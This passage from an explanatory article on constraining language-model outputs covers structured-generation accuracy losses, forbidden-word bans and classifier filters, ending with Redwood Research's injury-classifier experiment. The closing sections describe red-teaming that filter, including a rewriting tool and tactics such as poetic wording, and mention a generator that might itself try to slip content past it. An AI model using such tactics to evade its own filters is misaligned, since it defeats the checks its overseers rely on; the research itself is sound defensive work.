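|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

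Llama 3.2 3B lost 12 points when only the enforced schema contained the instruction, because the prompt then described one field name while the schema required another. It gained 8 points when the two names matched. Keeping the prompt and schema consistent is therefore a sensible default, though Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better with the mismatch.

Most effects on MATH-500 were too small to distinguish from chance. The results can also depend on how the decoder picks tokens. For a version of Qwen 7B that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, the enforced instruction raised the GSM8K score by 6 points with greedy decoding but lowered it by 13 with sampling at temperature 0.8. No wording is reliably best, so operators have to test field names on the model and settings they will use.

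### Answering first and formatting later

The studies disagree about the cause but support similar remedies, which all let the model work out the answer before it has to follow the format.

Two-pass generation does this with two calls. In Lee and colleagues' version, the first prompt contains only the task. The second contains the task, the model's free answer and the required format. The table shows how accuracy changed relative to free answers, averaged over all four formats, with the reasoning mode off.

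| Model | Science, one pass | Science, two passes | Mathematics, one pass | Mathematics, two passes | Logic, one pass | Logic, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | −6 | +1 | −7 | +2 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5 | +7 | −8 | −1 | −11 | +1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −2 | +8 | −5 | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | −5 | +4 | −7 | +1 | −4 | +2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 | +1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −8 | −7 | −6 | +1 | +1 | +5 |

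Two passes did significantly better than one in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. Many of the results are also better than the free-form answers. Reformatting alone could not explain that improvement, so the second call probably gives the model another chance to solve or finish the problem. Two passes take longer and use roughly twice as many tokens.

A reasoning mode lets the model do its hidden reasoning before it starts formatting, within a single call. With the mode on, formatted answers in mathematics and science were about as accurate as free-form ones. Turning it on significantly raised the accuracy of formatted answers in 43 of 72 comparisons and significantly lowered it in 11, 8 of which were on logic puzzles. Part of the improvement comes from the extra reasoning itself, which also helps free-form answers. The reasoning mode did not reduce the loss in writing quality,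 but a second pass recovered much of it for most models.

Other methods switch the mask on partway through a single output. CRANE, a 2025 method by Banerjee and colleagues, alternates between free reasoning and constrained text. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues let the model reason freely until it produces a trigger that switches on the mask. According to Lee and colleagues, this recovers about as much accuracy as two passes.

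Banerjee and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why such methods work. If a grammar allows only a finite set of outputs and leaves no room for reasoning, the model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Written reasoning removes this limit because each new token passes through the whole network again, with the earlier steps available as text. The proof doesn't apply directly to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field, because the model can still write out its steps there.

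Methods that start masking partway through produce output that begins with ordinary text. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* notes that if the format must be valid from the first token, as in a tool call, these methods reduce to ordinary masking. An operator who controls the receiving software can avoid this by removing the reasoning before passing on the rest.

### Drafting, then masking

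*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a form of two-pass generation. The model first writes an unconstrained draft. In a second call, which always applies a mask, it generates the final output with the draft in its context.

The draft raises *α*ₜ, the total probability of the allowed tokens from the previous section. A model that has just read an equation may give an opening brace a very low probability because "To solve this" is a more likely way to start. Once the context contains a finished solution, starting the JSON object becomes much more likely. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average *α*ₜ rose from 0.46 to 0.82, so the mask had less to change. The draft also makes the answer easier to predict. In the equation at the start of this section, the masked model gave the wrong answer 27 a probability of 0.46, but after a draft it gave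 14 a probability of almost 1.

Across six models and four benchmarks, the share of outputs that were both valid and correct rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5%. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 1B's share rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. The advantage was smaller but remained when both methods had the same total number of tokens. Running Qwen2.5 7B on all 500 competition problems took only 1.78 minutes, compared with 1.57, because the server handled many requests at once.

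The method recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Qwen2.5 14B solved 76.0% of the competition problems in its drafts, but only 58.6% of its final outputs were right, compared with 47.6% under ordinary masking. Depending on the model, the second call preserved 73% to 84% of the correct draft answers, and it almost never fixed a wrong one. When the answer is a short string, a program would avoid these errors by copying it from the draft into the JSON object, if it can find the answer reliably.

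Different models can also do the drafting and formatting. On GSM8K, a 7B model that drafted and a 1.5B model that formatted together beat a single 14B model under a mask. In another test, a small reasoning model solved 63.2% of the competition problems in free text, 51.2% with a mask applied only after its reasoning, and 62.6% when its draft was formatted in a separate step. Because a different model did that formatting, the test does not isolate the benefit of a separate draft.

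*The Constraint Tax* also supports solving the problem before formatting the answer, based on a smaller experiment on four models. Accuracy was 26.8% with an enforced answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema also had a rationale field, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards. Unlike formatting afterwards, adding a rationale field doesn't require a second call to the model. The rationale has to come before the answer so that the model can use it when answering.

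### Larger models and other kinds of rule

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none from an open-weight model above 32 billion. Larger or newer models may lose less accuracy, as the three closed models did, particularly if their developers train them on structured outputs. Size alone does not guarantee a smaller loss. On the competition problems, the 14B model lost more points under the mask than the 1B model, partly because it had more right answers to lose.

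The format tax also concerns formats that change only how an answer looks. When a grammar is part of the task, a mask can improve accuracy. In one of the benchmarks for draft-conditioned decoding, models translate English statements into logical formulas that a theorem prover checks. When the notation was only described in the prompt, no model scored above 1%, because the prover cannot check a formula with a syntax error. A mask raised the scores to between 15% and 23%.

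Constraining a model's output can help or hurt when it writes code. A mask that enforces correct syntax prevents some errors, but a checker for a full programming language often has to reject some valid programs to exclude all the invalid ones. *Language Models Need Some Space* (2026) reports that checkers that reject too many valid programs can significantly reduce a model's ability to write code that does what the user asked.

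Answering first and formatting later works only when an answer's form can change without changing its content, as when a finished solution goes into a JSON object. A rule such as "nobody gets hurt" applies to the content itself, so if the first draft of a story contains an injury, the second pass has to change what happens in the story.

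## Forbidding words

A ban on a single word is about the simplest content constraint, and models often obey it. In Vasileva's tests, they avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when the prompt contained no other constraint. They avoided a forbidden letter only 47% of the time, perhaps because models produce tokens and have no direct access to the letters inside them.

Vasileva's models wrote short essays, which usually didn't need the forbidden word. A ban is harder to follow when the word is the natural answer, and harder to enforce when the ban has to cover more than one spelling.

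### What counts as the word

A person who forbids "run" probably also wants to exclude "ran" and "running". Czech words can have many more such forms than English words. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) banned words from English-to-Czech translations and found that the output could contain a different form of a banned word. Training on stems, which are words with their endings removed, reduced the problem, but it persisted in many cases.

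A different problem arises when a forbidden word spans several tokens. For example, a model might write "catatonic" as `cat` and `atonic`. As Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) explain in *Antislop*, blocking the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. A mask that keeps track of the text can allow `cat` and block `atonic` only when it comes next. But the model has already written "cat" and has to finish the word some other way, perhaps with a misspelling like those that letter bans produced.

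Banning a word's stem or tokens does not block its synonyms. "The French capital" passes any check for "Paris", and so does "Parigi", the city's Italian name. These answers are fine if the ban is only about wording, but they defeat a ban meant to keep the answer secret.

### When the forbidden word is the natural answer

Rana studied bans on the most natural answer to a prompt. The experiments used 2,500 prompts, split equally among idioms, facts, common sense, creative descriptions and surreal scenes. Each prompt had one expected answer, such as "beans" for "Spill the ___". To confirm that the answer was natural, a judge model had to give the same word without being shown it.

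Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told to reply with exactly one English word, but not the expected one. It answered each prompt 16 times, for a total of 40,000 samples. The results come from a revised version of the paper, for which Rana corrected several errors in the January 2026 original and reran every experiment.

Rana measures how natural the forbidden word is by its semantic pressure, *P*₀, which is the probability that the model's answer would start with that word if there were no ban. To calculate it, Rana takes each way of writing the word, such as "Paris" or "PARIS", multiplies the probability that the model writes it by the probability that the word then ends, and adds up the results. The second probability excludes longer words such as "Parisian". If the model writes "Paris" with probability 0.90 and ends the word there with probability 0.98, that spelling contributes 0.882.

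The ban failed more often as pressure rose:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a logistic curve to the samples:

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2.95 − 2.76 × *P*₀))

At a pressure of 0, the exponent is 2.95 and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 19.1), or about 5%. At 0.5, the exponent is 1.57 and the probability is 17%. At 1, the exponent is 0.19 and the probability is 45%. So when the prompt forbids a word, it appears in fewer than half of the answers, even if the model would otherwise almost certainly use it.

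The curve describes averages, and prompts with the same pressure differed widely. An operator can use the curve to estimate how often a type of question will cause violations, but not to predict whether a particular question will.

The one-word format also made the task unusually hard, because the forbidden word was often the only correct answer that fit. If "Paris" was forbidden, for example, the model could not answer "the city on the Seine" without breaking the length rule. Violations would probably be rarer in ordinary writing, where the model could rephrase.

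### Where the ban takes effect

To find out why some bans fail, Rana compared 624 prompts where the model's greedy answer contained the forbidden word (failures) with 1,876 where it did not (successes). In the highest pressure band, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from how failure is defined, since greedy decoding picks a word only if its probability is still high.

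Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, which process the text in turn. Each layer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream, whose final value determines the logits. A technique called the logit lens converts the stream at an earlier layer into probabilities, as if the model stopped there.

The forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 in every group, then rose sharply. In the highest pressure band without the ban, it ended at 0.94 in failures and 0.93 in successes. With the ban, it ended at 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes.

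In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, such as the instruction, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at each position. In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures, while the feed-forward network raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Successes and failures therefore differed much more in the feed-forward contribution than in the attention contribution. If all other logits stayed the same, an extra 2.8 would multiply the word's odds by about 16.

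These comparisons show where successes and failures differ but not what causes the difference. To test the cause, Rana used activation patching on 125 failures and 125 successes. Rana ran the model on each prompt with and without the ban, then repeated the run with the ban while patching one layer. At the position where the answer begins, the patch replaced that layer's residual stream with the one from the run without the ban. If that part of the stream carried the ban's effect, the replacement should undo it.

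Replacing the stream at layer 17 or earlier changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. When the model successfully avoided the word, replacements up to layer 25 raised its probability by at most 0.07, compared with 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 result is guaranteed, because no layer follows it and the replacement reproduces the output without the ban. The earlier results are more informative. After a replacement at layer 25, the two remaining layers could still use the instruction elsewhere in the prompt, and they suppressed most of the word's probability. Successful suppression therefore seems to happen mainly in the last two layers.

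In failures, replacing the stream from about layer 20 onwards *lowered* the word's probability by up to 0.15, which means the ban had made the forbidden word more likely. But this average gives far too much weight to low-pressure failures, in which the ban typically raised the word's probability. The patching sample took equal numbers of failures from all five pressure bands, whereas 70% of all failures were in the highest band.

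### Whether naming the word makes it more likely

"Do not say Paris" contains the word "Paris", so the ban itself might prompt the model to say it. One possible sign of this is that the model attends more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "Do not". This pattern occurred in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so it cannot explain why bans fail. The original version of the paper had not measured how common its proposed signs of failure were among successes.

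Comparing probabilities directly works better. The ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out. In the remaining 33%, it changed the probability little. Naming the word is therefore a risk, but most failures happen because the ban has too little effect. Rana suggests rules that don't name the word, such as a ban on naming any city, but did not test them.

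Psychologists have described a similar effect in people, who may think of a white bear more when told not to. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) looked for this rebound in language models by measuring word probabilities rather than generated text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested how well a concept could be recovered from a model's activations. Recovery worked best when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat less well when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far less well when the prompt left it out. Telling the model to suppress the concept left it active but did not consistently make it stronger than an ordinary mention did.

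### Static bans and backtracking

Software can also enforce a ban during generation. A static ban blocks a fixed list of tokens at every step, so banning `cat` can also block "catatonic". Backtracking waits until the forbidden word is complete, returns to its first token, makes that token less likely at that position and samples again. The token `cat` remains available everywhere else.

Paech and colleagues compared the two methods on long lists of words and phrases that Gemma 3 12B overuses in fiction. A judge model rated the quality of Gemma's stories without bans at 67.8 out of 100. With static bans on 8,000 patterns, quality fell to 28, and the stories became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent. Backtracking removed every banned pattern without lowering quality, but it cut throughput by 69% with 1,000 patterns and 96% with 8,000. A ban on a few words should slow generation far less, because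 the software would rarely have to backtrack.

Backtracking can also discourage a word without forbidding it. Paech and colleagues multiply the probability of the word's first token by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestries, "tapestry" is on the list, and *s* is 0.2. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005. The sampler discards any candidate less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, so it still picks "tapestry". The essay can therefore name its subject, but the method no longer guarantees that listed words never appear.

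### Four methods in a game of Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a target word for others to guess, without using the forbidden words on a card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian cards to compare prompting, static bans, backtracking and steering. It tested Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which ran with and without its reasoning mode. A description was also invalid if it used a word related to a forbidden one or the target itself. The table shows the share of valid descriptions and, in brackets, the share that contained the target.

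| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of forbidden words | 34.0% (1.5%) | 24.7% (12.9%) | 34.0% (4.1%) |
| Prompting | 91.2% (1.5%) | 72.2% (3.1%) | 97.4% (2.1%) |
| Static ban | 98.5% (1.5%) | 82.5% (17.5%) | 92.3% (7.7%) |
| Backtracking | 96.4% (3.6%) | 82.0% (17.5%) | 87.1% (12.4%) |
| Steering | 55.7% (1.0%) | – | – |

With reasoning on, prompting beat both kinds of ban. The bans did block the forbidden words. Almost all their failures were descriptions that contained the target, which was not on the list of blocked words and which no prompt told the models to avoid. With static bans, every failure was of this kind.

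Prompting reduced leaks in gpt-oss-20b, perhaps because a list of forbidden words makes the task recognisable as Taboo. An obvious fix is to add the target to the blocked words, which would probably put the bans ahead in all three columns, though nobody has tested how it would affect the descriptions.

Static bans on stems could also be very broad. One card forbade "per la miseria", an exclamation that contains the common words for "for" and "the". The software treated each word as a separate stem and blocked 2,171 tokens, including the start of unrelated words such as "larghezza" (width). Static bans blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000, while backtracking blocked none in advance.

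Steering pushed Gemma's activations away from directions associated with the forbidden words, which the prompt did not mention. It helped, but much less than listing the words in the prompt. It also made Gemma switch out of Italian, often into English, French or Spanish, in 45% of the steered descriptions that people later read. The checker looked for Italian stems, so it could miss a forbidden word translated into another language.

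People guessed the target from 24 of 63 descriptions written under bans (38%), 9 of 29 written under steering (31%) and 15 of 64 written under prompting (23%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that bans lead a model to write precise paraphrases, while prompting leads it to write vaguely. The evidence for this is thin, because the samples are small enough that the differences could be due to chance. Leaks may also have helped people guess, since a description that contains the target gives it away.

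People's descriptions were far more useful than the models'. Other people guessed the target from 95% of the spontaneous descriptions and 85% of the carefully written ones, but the checker accepted only 82% of the spontaneous ones. Nearly all avoided the exact words on the card, so most of the violations were related forms of those words. Many of the models' descriptions obeyed the rules but were useless. For example, Gemma under a ban described "semolino" (semolina) as a small, salty drop of liquid, such as a tear.

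### Obedient answers with less in them

Even a trivial ban can make an answer much less informative. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models 40 questions on topics such as vaccines and job interviews. They added one of eight bans to each question, such as a ban on commas, lists or the word "the". GPT-4o rated the comprehensiveness of the answers with and without the ban from 1 to 10, viewing them side by side in random order.

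| Model | Change in rating | Pairs in which the unrestricted answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48.1% | 99.7% |

The paper gives the range as 14% to 48% because a different judge put Mistral's loss at 14.2%. These percentages are drops in a rating, not shares of lost content. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's rating fell from 8.9 points to 6.6.

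Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the only models with published compliance rates, complied in 94% and 96% of answers, respectively. "No commas" was among the rules they followed most often, but also among those that damaged their answers most. Llama followed it 99% of the time, but in one example its answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297. Qwen's average rating fell from 9.0 to 2.6 under the same rule.

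Banning "the" also did considerable damage, so the problem extends beyond punctuation and layout. Even telling Qwen to skip openers such as "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113.

Ten people with scientific or technical training repeated the comparison for three of the models, without knowing which answers came from a ban. Their comprehensiveness ratings fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the judge model's figures. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that ratings of information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of style, which suggests that the evaluators were not just reacting to style. However, their information average leaves out factual correctness, which fell less, and including it lowers the ratio to between 1.3 and 2.0. The evaluators also rated the shorter answers less concise, so a general dislike of these answers may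 have affected every score.

### Instruction tuning and planning

The same bans did much less harm to base models. Ratings fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, and rose by 7% for Qwen. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning causes the loss, because it teaches models to be helpful through a few fixed patterns, such as a friendly opening followed by a structured list. When a ban rules out part of the pattern, the model gives a minimal answer instead.

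The comparison supports this explanation, but base models may instead lose little because they ignore the ban. Compliance rates for the base models would show whether they do. The base models' answers also started at only about 6 points out of 10, and for Mistral the difference between a loss of 11% and one of 17% is small.

The tuned models could write longer answers that obeyed the bans. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used two-pass generation on ten questions, applying bans on commas and on "the" only in the second pass. The table shows how much of the unrestricted answer's word count remained.

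| Model | Ban in the original prompt | Free answer, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore call the collapse a failure of planning, not of ability. The test measured length, though, and long text can still be poor. In one example, Qwen wrote 402 words about vaccines with no ban, 55 with "the" forbidden, and 323 in the rewrite. The rewrite kept all seven steps of the explanation but largely just deleted "the", leaving phrases such as "prompting immune system". Qwen also had real difficulty writing without commas, since even the rewrite kept only 40% of the length.

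A simple statistical model could predict an answer's length from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. It explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length for the tuned models and none for the base models. As evidence of planning, this adds little to the finding that bans shorten answers. The data mixed prompts with and without bans, so if bans reliably shorten answers, the statistical model could predict a short answer just by detecting a ban.

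### The judges' blind spot

A common way to measure quality is to have a judge model score each answer on its own. By this method, the bans reduced Llama's measured quality by only 3.5%, compared with 23.4% when the same judge saw both answers. For the ban on lists, separate scoring showed no loss, while side-by-side comparison showed a 12.9% loss. A short answer can be accurate and clear, so a judge may not detect what is missing without the fuller version for comparison.

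The separate scores averaged four qualities, including clarity, while the side-by-side figure covers only comprehensiveness. Seeing two answers together may also exaggerate the difference between them. Still, an operator who checks only compliance and separate scores could easily miss a large change in the answers.

### Whether the answers are merely shorter

The prompts didn't ask for long answers, so a shorter answer isn't necessarily worse. To test whether the bans removed only padding, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had GPT-4o list the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and check which also appeared in the answer under the ban. Across three models, the answers under bans kept 49% of the length and 50% of the claims. If the models had cut only padding, most of the claims should have remained.

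Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues consider the ban on lists their clearest evidence, because those answers kept 89% of the length but only 58% of the claims. These figures also show a weakness in the test, because models sample their answers, and even two unrestricted answers to the same question would make somewhat different claims. The study did not measure how much they would differ, but the ban on lists gives a rough idea, since it barely shortened the answers of two of the models.

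| Model | Length kept, no lists | Claims kept, no lists | Length kept, no commas | Claims kept, no commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 59% | 52% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 106% | 59% | 39% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 56% | 11% | 34% |

When lists were banned, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than its unrestricted ones, and GPT-4o rated them almost as comprehensive, but they left out 41% of the claims in the unrestricted answers. Much of that difference must be ordinary variation between answers. Llama's answers without commas were just over half as long as its answers without lists, but kept nearly as many of the original claims. The longer answers may have added new claims, but the test did not count those.

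The objection therefore has some force for Llama and Mistral, where the human ratings are better evidence of a loss than the claim counts. It fails for Qwen under the comma ban, where answers kept a tenth of their length and a third of their claims. Comparing pairs of unrestricted answers in the same way would show how much of the apparent loss is due to chance.

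## Forbidding a kind of event with a classifier filter

A rule such as "nobody gets hurt" takes judgement to check, and people could not read every output of a service that produces millions. A classifier filter gives the job to a second model, in a loop of four steps:

1. The language model, here called the generator, writes a complete output.
2. The classifier, trained on examples that people have labelled, scores the output from 0 to 1. A higher score means that the output is more likely to break the rule.
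3. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software discards the output and returns to step 1.
4. Otherwise, the software returns the output to the user.

This is the plain rejection method from the section on masking, except that the checker can be wrong.

### How many bad outputs get through

Three rates determine how often the filter fails. The base rate *b* is the share of the generator's outputs that break the rule. The miss rate *m* is the share of bad outputs that the classifier accepts, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of good outputs that it rejects. A random output is both bad and accepted with probability *bm*, and both good and accepted with probability (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*). The share of accepted outputs that are bad is therefore

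*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose that 2% of outputs are bad, the classifier misses 1% of those, and it rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, 2,000 are bad and 20 of them get through, along with 88,200 of the 98,000 good ones. The failure rate is 20 / 88,220, or about 0.023%.

Misses affect the failure rate much more than false alarms do. Cutting the miss rate to a tenth cuts the failure rate to about a tenth. Raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 25% only raises the failure rate from 0.023% to 0.027%, though the generator then has to write 1.36 outputs for each accepted one instead of 1.13. An operator can therefore use a strict threshold, as long as the outputs that pass it are still good.

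The calculation uses one base rate for every prompt, but injuries are far more common in a fight scene than in a conversation over dinner. The next table shows results for the same classifier at different base rates.

| Prompt | Bad outputs before filtering | Average attempts | Bad outputs after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet scene | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.001% |
| Average prompt | 2% | 1.1 | 0.023% |
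| Fight scene | 90% | 10.1 | 9.1% |

For the fight scene, the filter keeps rejecting outputs and the model keeps generating new ones, and each new bad output is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. A few such prompts can account for most of the bad outputs that the filter accepts. If one prompt in a hundred were like the fight scene and the overall base rate were still 2%, about 0.10% of accepted outputs would be bad, more than four times the figure calculated from the averages.

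### The injury experiment

In August 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began trying to build a story generator that would never describe anyone getting hurt. Describing an injury stood in for the catastrophic acts that a future AI system must never commit. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the finished filter and reports the main results.

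The generator was GPT-Neo, an open-weight model with 2.7 billion parameters that the team fine-tuned on fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, it wrote one more. The team mistakenly used only the first part of an archive sorted by file name, so most of the stories were about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a character in a prompt asked for the narrator's name, the model answered "Alex" about 70% of the time.

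The classifier was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a model that processes text but does not generate it. Its first training set contained 166,210 prompts with completions, about 10% of which described an injury. Random excerpts would have included too few injuries, so the team searched for passages likely to contain one. For example, "sliced" was a good sign of an injury if the passage also mentioned a sword and did not mention bread.

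### Deciding what counts as an injury

More than 100 people labelled the completions, but 25 of them did over 95% of the work. They had to answer yes if the most natural reading of the sentence introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than the prompt had suggested. The injury had to have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted.

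This definition was hard to apply to fan fiction. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, so the labellers had to ask about vampires, who are dead but much like people, and about the Terminator, who is a cyborg. In some stories, whether a character is sentient is a plot twist. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, the guide to such cases ran to eight pages and counted damage to vampires, elves, dragons and werewolves, but not to zombies.

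The guide made the labels fairly consistent. On ordinary completions in the final test, two labellers disagreed in 0.4% of cases, and a third person decided those. On examples that people had written to fool the classifier, they disagreed in 10.2%. During training, the team counted "unsure" as an injury to make the classifier cautious. The final test left out the "unsure" option because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, so labellers marked many borderline sentences "yes".

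Some early failures were hard to call borderline. In September 2021 the best classifier at the time accepted "I dropped my baby as I ran" and, after a gunshot, "It had the effect that you'd expect." Redwood Research decided at that stage not to count a miss if the generator also failed to recognize the injury. The team tested this by having the generator continue the story and checking whether the character seemed to be hurt.

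### The quality condition and the threshold

A filter that rejects every completion lets no injuries through but is useless, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured how filtering affected quality. People compared a filtered completion with an unfiltered one for the same prompt and chose the better, with a tie counting as half a win for each. If filtering did no harm, the filtered completions would win 50% of the time. The team chose the strictest threshold at which they could be confident that this win rate stayed above 48%.

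That threshold was extremely strict, with the final classifier rejecting any completion that scored above 0.18%. The score is not a true probability of injury, however, and the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless completions, including one that only described a cracked mirror. During filtering it rejected 50% to 60% of the generator's completions, because the generator made the most attempts on prompts where its completions kept failing. If 100 attempts at a prompt all failed, the system returned no text.

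In a direct test on 5,000 prompts, completions from the final filter won 49.4% of comparisons with unfiltered ones. This measure is not very sensitive, because when the unfiltered completion would have passed the filter anyway, both completions come from the same pool and neither has an advantage. The entire loss must come from the remaining quarter or so of comparisons, where the filtered completions would have won about 48%, still a small loss for so strict a filter.

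Story continuation suited a strict filter because a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler said in episode 17 of Filan's podcast (2022) that a filter could probably not be this strict without a larger loss of quality on tasks where few outputs are good. The test also covered only the next sentence, so it could not show whether a whole story would become dull. A filter can also favour evasive completions. When Astral Codex Ten tried a scene about a nuclear bomb, the only completion that passed was the start of an author's note to the reader.

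### Failures on ordinary prompts

Ziegler and colleagues measured the failure rate on 100,033 new completions of randomly chosen prompts. Without a filter, 2.4% of the completions described an injury. The table compares the first classifier with three later versions, each also trained on a further set of examples written to fool it.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless completions rejected | Injuries left after filtering |
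|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 0.0030% |
| Plus examples written by hand | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 0.0049% |
| Plus automatic paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 0.0034% |
| Plus examples written with a special tool | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 0.0022% |

The last column accounts for differences between prompts. For each prompt, Ziegler and colleagues generated 100 more completions and measured what share the classifier accepted. They then weighted the prompt by 1 divided by that share, so a prompt that needed ten attempts on average counted ten times as much as one that needed one. For the first classifier, the simple formula above gives 0.0027%, close to the weighted estimate of 0.0030%.

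The first filter, which had no training against deliberate attacks, therefore reduced injuries by a factor of about 800. The later versions were not noticeably better or worse. Each classifier had only two or three misses, so the test could hardly have detected a difference, but they also performed alike at looser thresholds, where there were many more misses to compare.

The true failure rate could be several times higher than these estimates. The 95% interval for the first classifier runs from 0 to 0.007%, and Ziegler and colleagues think even this is too narrow, because one missed injury on a heavily weighted prompt would raise the estimate substantially. The test was also much too small to confirm the 99.999% reliability that Surge AI, which supplied many of the labellers, gives as the project's aim. The test covered a narrow range of injuries because the generator wrote mostly in the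 style of Alex Rider stories.

The missed completions were mild. All four classifiers accepted "You're better off just remembering your past life in this life", which implies that someone once died. The researchers judged only one of the four missed completions clearly injurious, and it too merely implied that a character called Alex had died.

In 2021, Redwood Research suggested that, for difficult prompts, the software could make the classifier's threshold stricter after each rejection. If the classifier has rejected 99 completions and accepts the hundredth, that acceptance is unusually likely to be a mistake. A simpler option is to return a refusal after far fewer than 100 attempts.

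### Looking for failures on purpose

A filter with a low failure rate on ordinary prompts can still fail when someone is trying to get an injury past it. Ziegler and colleagues used adversarial training to make this harder. In each round, people looked for injuries that the classifier accepted, and the team added them to the training data and trained a new classifier.

In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand while watching the classifier's score. They could submit an example once the score fell below 5%, a much looser limit than the final threshold. GPT-3 then paraphrased successful examples. People labelled the paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which added 12,514 more examples.

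For the third round, the team built a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up replacements, sorted by how much they would lower the score. The contractors edited passages that contained an injury until the classifier accepted them, producing 4,904 examples.

Surge AI describes two tactics that worked. One was to say that something had to happen to prevent an injury, then that it didn't happen. For example, Jackie must press a button before the timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. The other was to describe the injury poetically, such as by calling blood a "wine-colored wetness".

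The team then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one new failure.

| Method | First classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but a determined person could still find one in under an hour. The figures without the tool come from a small experiment, and the 95% interval for the 44-minute estimate is 31 to 67 minutes.

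These are failures of the classifier, not necessarily of the whole system. The contractors could write the completion as well as the prompt, so they could submit sentences that GPT-Neo would almost never produce. A user who controls only the prompt would have a harder task. In the podcast, Ziegler justified the stricter test by saying that a future generator might itself be trying to get something past the filter, and could then choose whatever wording worked.

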